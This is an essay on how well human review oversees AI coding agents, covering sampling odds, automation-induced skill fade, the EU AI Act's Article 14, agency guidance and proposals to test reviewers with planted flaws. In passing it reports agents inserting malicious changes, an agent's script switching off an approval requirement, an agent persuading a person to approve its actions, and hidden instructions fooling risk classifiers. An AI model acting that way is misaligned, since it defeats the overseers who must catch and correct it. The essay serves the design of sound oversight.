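Random checks would be a compromise that takes little of reviewers' time. Suppose people closely read 5% of routine changes, chosen at random, and catch half of the sabotage they read. Any single malicious change has only a 2.5% chance of being caught, so random checks are a poor defence against one well-placed backdoor. But an agent that made 40 malicious changes would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and a single catch could lead the company to search everything else the agent had written.

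### The skill that supervision needs

People who review only the difficult cases may lose the ability to review them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how this problem arises in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

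Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring a system and taking over from it. People are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, however motivated they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a current understanding of the process, which an operator who hasn't been running it needs time to rebuild. The operator is also likely to take over at the worst moment, since the automatic system stops coping only when something unusual has happened.

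Her argument about decisions applies especially well to capable agents. If a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

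Software may be in the same position now. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years and so had learned the work before agents could do it for them. Even they found agents' code hard to review. Monperrus imagines specifiers who would receive only the changes that other agents flagged as uncertain or risky, and who would get less and less practice at reading code.

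Medicine provides some evidence that skill can fade this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

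The operators Bainbridge described often had minutes to act, while a code reviewer can usually take a day, look things up and ask for help. Some skills may also become unnecessary, as most programmers no longer need to write machine instructions by hand. But someone has to be able to tell when an AI reviewer is wrong, and that skill is hard to maintain if the reviewer almost never makes mistakes.

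Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training operators. A company could train code reviewers by planting harmless flaws in some changes, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and removing the flaws before merging. Airport security software already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted flaws give reviewers practice, make it less rare to find something, and let the company measure its catch rate. They also use up reviewing hours, which are already the scarcest resource when agents produce more than people can read.

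## Laws, official guidance and company rules that rely on human review

A rule can require a person to approve an agent's actions without requiring any evidence that the person would notice a dangerous one. Suppose two companies each have an employee approve every payment their agents propose. Last year, one company tested its employee by adding 50 fraudulent payments to the queue, and the employee refused 45 of them. The other company has never run such a test. Both comply with a rule requiring human approval, but only the first has measured how well its employee catches fraudulent payments.

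Most current rules would treat these companies alike. Lawmakers and security agencies have specified in some detail when a person should be involved and what powers that person needs, but they have written much less about how to check whether that person catches problems.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mainly requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers, who under Article 26 must have the competence, training and authority for the job. If a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

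The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table pairs each with a test that a company could run, though Article 14 doesn't require any of these tests.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How a company could test it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Plant faults in ordinary work and count how many the overseer notices |
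| Stay aware of automation bias | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the overseer accepts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask the overseer what a sample of outputs means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Have the overseer reverse some decisions and check that each reversal takes effect |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Press stop during a trial run and time how long the system keeps acting |

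The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because a person can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also argue that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects other causes, such as the setting in which people use a system. An overseer with ten seconds for each decision will probably rely on the system, even with extensive training.

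Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that. But the article doesn't define how effective oversight has to be. The overseers' job is also hard, because they are there particularly to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, and those may well be the hardest to see.

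The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Separate checks make it harder for one person to sway the other, but they help less if both people are looking at the same blurred picture.

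These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies time to get technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. The Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If the time horizons of AI models doubled about every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they would double more than four times in that period.

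### How far Article 14 reaches coding agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose coding agent in its usual work. The Act classes a system as high-risk based on its intended use. Annex III includes recruitment, access to education, biometrics and some uses in critical infrastructure, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and machinery. Software development is on neither list. An agent that repairs an online shop's checkout page therefore falls outside Article 14, even if it could delete the shop's customer database.

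The same agent could come under Article 14 if it were used for a different purpose. If a company adapted it to rank job applicants, it would normally become a high-risk system, and the company could take on the provider's duties because it had changed the agent's purpose. Whether Article 14 would cover an agent that helps run a power grid is less clear, because that depends largely on whether the agent counts as a safety component.

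Article 14 also concerns the oversight of a system in use. If a coding agent writes part of the program that ranks applicants, somebody must be able to oversee the rankings, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the agent's code before release. The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity, might lead the provider to review the code anyway. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, but these don't include having a person approve each action an agent takes.

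Article 14 gives powers to the people a deployer chooses to oversee its own system, so it would not have helped the maintainer of myNetwork. An open-source maintainer who receives a pull request from somebody else's agent has no stop button and may not know that an agent wrote the code.

### Government guidance on agents

Several governments published advice in 2026 that deals with agents much more directly, though it isn't law. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework in January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance, define significant checkpoints that need human approval, add technical controls, and train users. The ministry warns that people may over-trust a system because it has performed reliably. The framework therefore combines approval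 checkpoints with regular audits and real-time monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

Singapore updated the framework in May with industry case studies, some on automation bias, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Rajah & Tann Asia describes a case study on CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent that can write, test and deploy code, so the framework, unlike Article 14, is clearly meant to cover coding agents.

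Regular audits could show whether approvers catch dangerous actions, but only if auditors check for that. An auditor who checked only that a second person's account had approved each change would have passed every pull request at Bashi, including those whose only valid approval came from an agent.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, are stricter. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For example, an agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend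 agreement among several agents as well as human approval.

The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include system resets, deletion of critical records and outgoing network connections. Approving each connection could overwhelm a reviewer, since an agent may make hundreds in a day. An organisation would first need a list of permitted destinations, so that the reviewer saw only connections to other destinations. The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

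The Five Eyes agencies also come closest to asking for proof that review works. They recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, and they count human approval as one. Such an assessment might have exposed the weakness at Bashi, where an agent's script briefly switched off the approval requirement. A thorough one would also check whether an agent can persuade a person to approve its actions, as happened in Fedora. But the agencies don't say what result would be good enough, and their recommendation doesn't cover how often reviewers notice dangerous actions.

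Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice distinguishes three arrangements, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, the agent works without human review.

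For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, with named people responsible for the agent. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the country's standard for its own government, allows a human to be either in or on the loop, but also calls for human review at key stages and a way for people to intervene in irreversible actions.

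To make human review practical, the NCSC suggests that organisations may want to start by running agents in office hours, when more people are available to watch. In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned activity began on a Saturday and the alert came the following Tuesday. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping the program.

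The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This would help reviewers outside the organisation. If AISI's agent had labelled its messages this way, Demir would not have had to assume that he was arguing with a human. An agent that invents false identities might remove a label it controls, so the network would have to add the label.

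### Company rules about approval

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns customers that sending every action to a person for review leads to rubber-stamping. Its guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends sorting actions by risk. An agent could read data without approval, one reviewer would approve each low-risk change, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need stricter approval. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

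Fixed rules should determine an action's final risk rating. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because hidden instructions could cause the model to label a dangerous request low-risk. Reviewers should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. This gives them more to check, but it also gives the agent a chance to persuade them. By contrast, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

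AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a specific command or resource. It tells customers not to issue broad approvals, which "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing approvals that broad.

Even AWS's documents differ on which actions people should approve. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions without approval and medium-risk actions while an operator is kept informed. Only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person. A small, reversible change to a database would therefore need a reviewer under the other document but not under this one. For a busy agent, that could be a difference of hundreds of approvals a day.

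AWS also tells customers to record who approved each action, when the request arrived and when the reviewer answered, and to look for signs of reviewer fatigue. Response times can expose careless approval, since nobody can read a 400-line change in four seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may still miss a flaw.

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* recounts a report that an agent had disrupted an AWS cost-analysis service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a faulty set of permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If Amazon was right about the cause, correct permissions would have prevented the disruption without anyone reviewing the agent's actions. Peer review is a useful second check, provided that the reviewer notices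 when the permissions are too broad.

Other companies are having people approve fewer actions. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for many users, and the company that He and colleagues studied began approving some pull requests automatically. A business that uses auto mode can still require human approval for certain actions, as Garner Health does for messages to other people. Unless someone sets up this requirement, a high-impact action that the classifier wrongly allows will run without the human approval that the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

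### Who takes the blame

Oversight rules can do harm if they make an unsafe system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks the results.

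Green was writing about government decisions, but the argument also applies to coding agents. Suppose a company's agents would make 100 dangerous attempts a year with no human approver. Managers then give the agents more access because a person will be approving their actions, and the number of attempts doubles to 200. If the approver refuses 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 173 get through, which is 73% more than with no approver.

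The evidence supports the complaint that rules often assume good oversight without creating the conditions for it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and claims there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong, because when Braz and colleagues told reviewers to look for security problems, the reviewers found about half of the planted flaws.

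In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people at first blamed on the operators. A light in the control room had gone out when a valve received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

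Permission prompts can mislead people. A developer may see only an agent's request to run a script called "cleanup", and approve it. If the script deletes a live database, the log will record the approval but not that the prompt left out what the developer needed to know.

The best reply to both critics is that somebody still needs the authority to refuse. Demir could warn people about the malicious code in July, but only someone with authority over the project could reject it. A classifier can also block an action, but unlike a named approver, it can't answer to an injured customer or resist a manager who wants the safeguards relaxed. Approvers may also take more care over a decision if they know they will have to explain it.

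This reply works only if the approver has enough time, information and power to do the job. A developer who has to clear 200 prompts in a morning can be blamed for a bad approval but could hardly have prevented it. It also matters who else is accountable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advises teams to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. If those names are recorded, investigators can start with whoever gave the agent access to the live database instead of stopping at the developer who approved the action.

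### Requiring evidence that review works

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed. For AI agents, the most direct evidence would be the share of planted dangerous actions that the reviewer catches during ordinary work.

Medicine has a precedent for testing human reviewers. Specialists who read mammograms for Britain's breast-screening programme take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which gives them sets of difficult cases with known outcomes and shows them how their results compare with their colleagues'. Routine work alone gives readers few chances to discover what they miss, because cancers are rare in screening, just as dangerous actions by AI agents are rare.

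The number of planted cases depends on how high a catch rate the company wants to demonstrate. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted cases, the company can be about 95% confident that their true catch rate for such cases is at least 90%. If they miss one, the company needs 46 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. Demonstrating a 99% catch rate takes 299 cases without a miss. At half an hour per pull request, reviewers would need about 15 hours to test for 90% and 150 hours to test for 99%. Testing them on permission prompts would take much less time, because each prompt takes only seconds to answer.

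A fair test would also count how many harmless actions the reviewers refused. The planted cases should arrive unannounced and include some that the company's automated reviewer missed. Ideally, an outside assessor would choose them, because a company could easily pass by planting obvious ones. Even then, a good score would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and a capable agent might find another.

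Such a test would protect people only if failing it had consequences. A rule might allow a company to rely on human approval for permanent deletions if its approvers stop at least 90% of the deletions planted to test them. If they stopped fewer, the company would have to take away the agent's permission to delete or keep backups the agent couldn't reach, instead of asking approvers to pay more attention. Approvers who performed like Anthropic's testers would fail by a wide margin.

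The EU might not need to change the AI Act to do this, because Article 14 already calls for effective oversight and technical standards can specify what that means. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards take account of research on automation bias. Before the first high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, the people writing the standards could add tests with planted cases.
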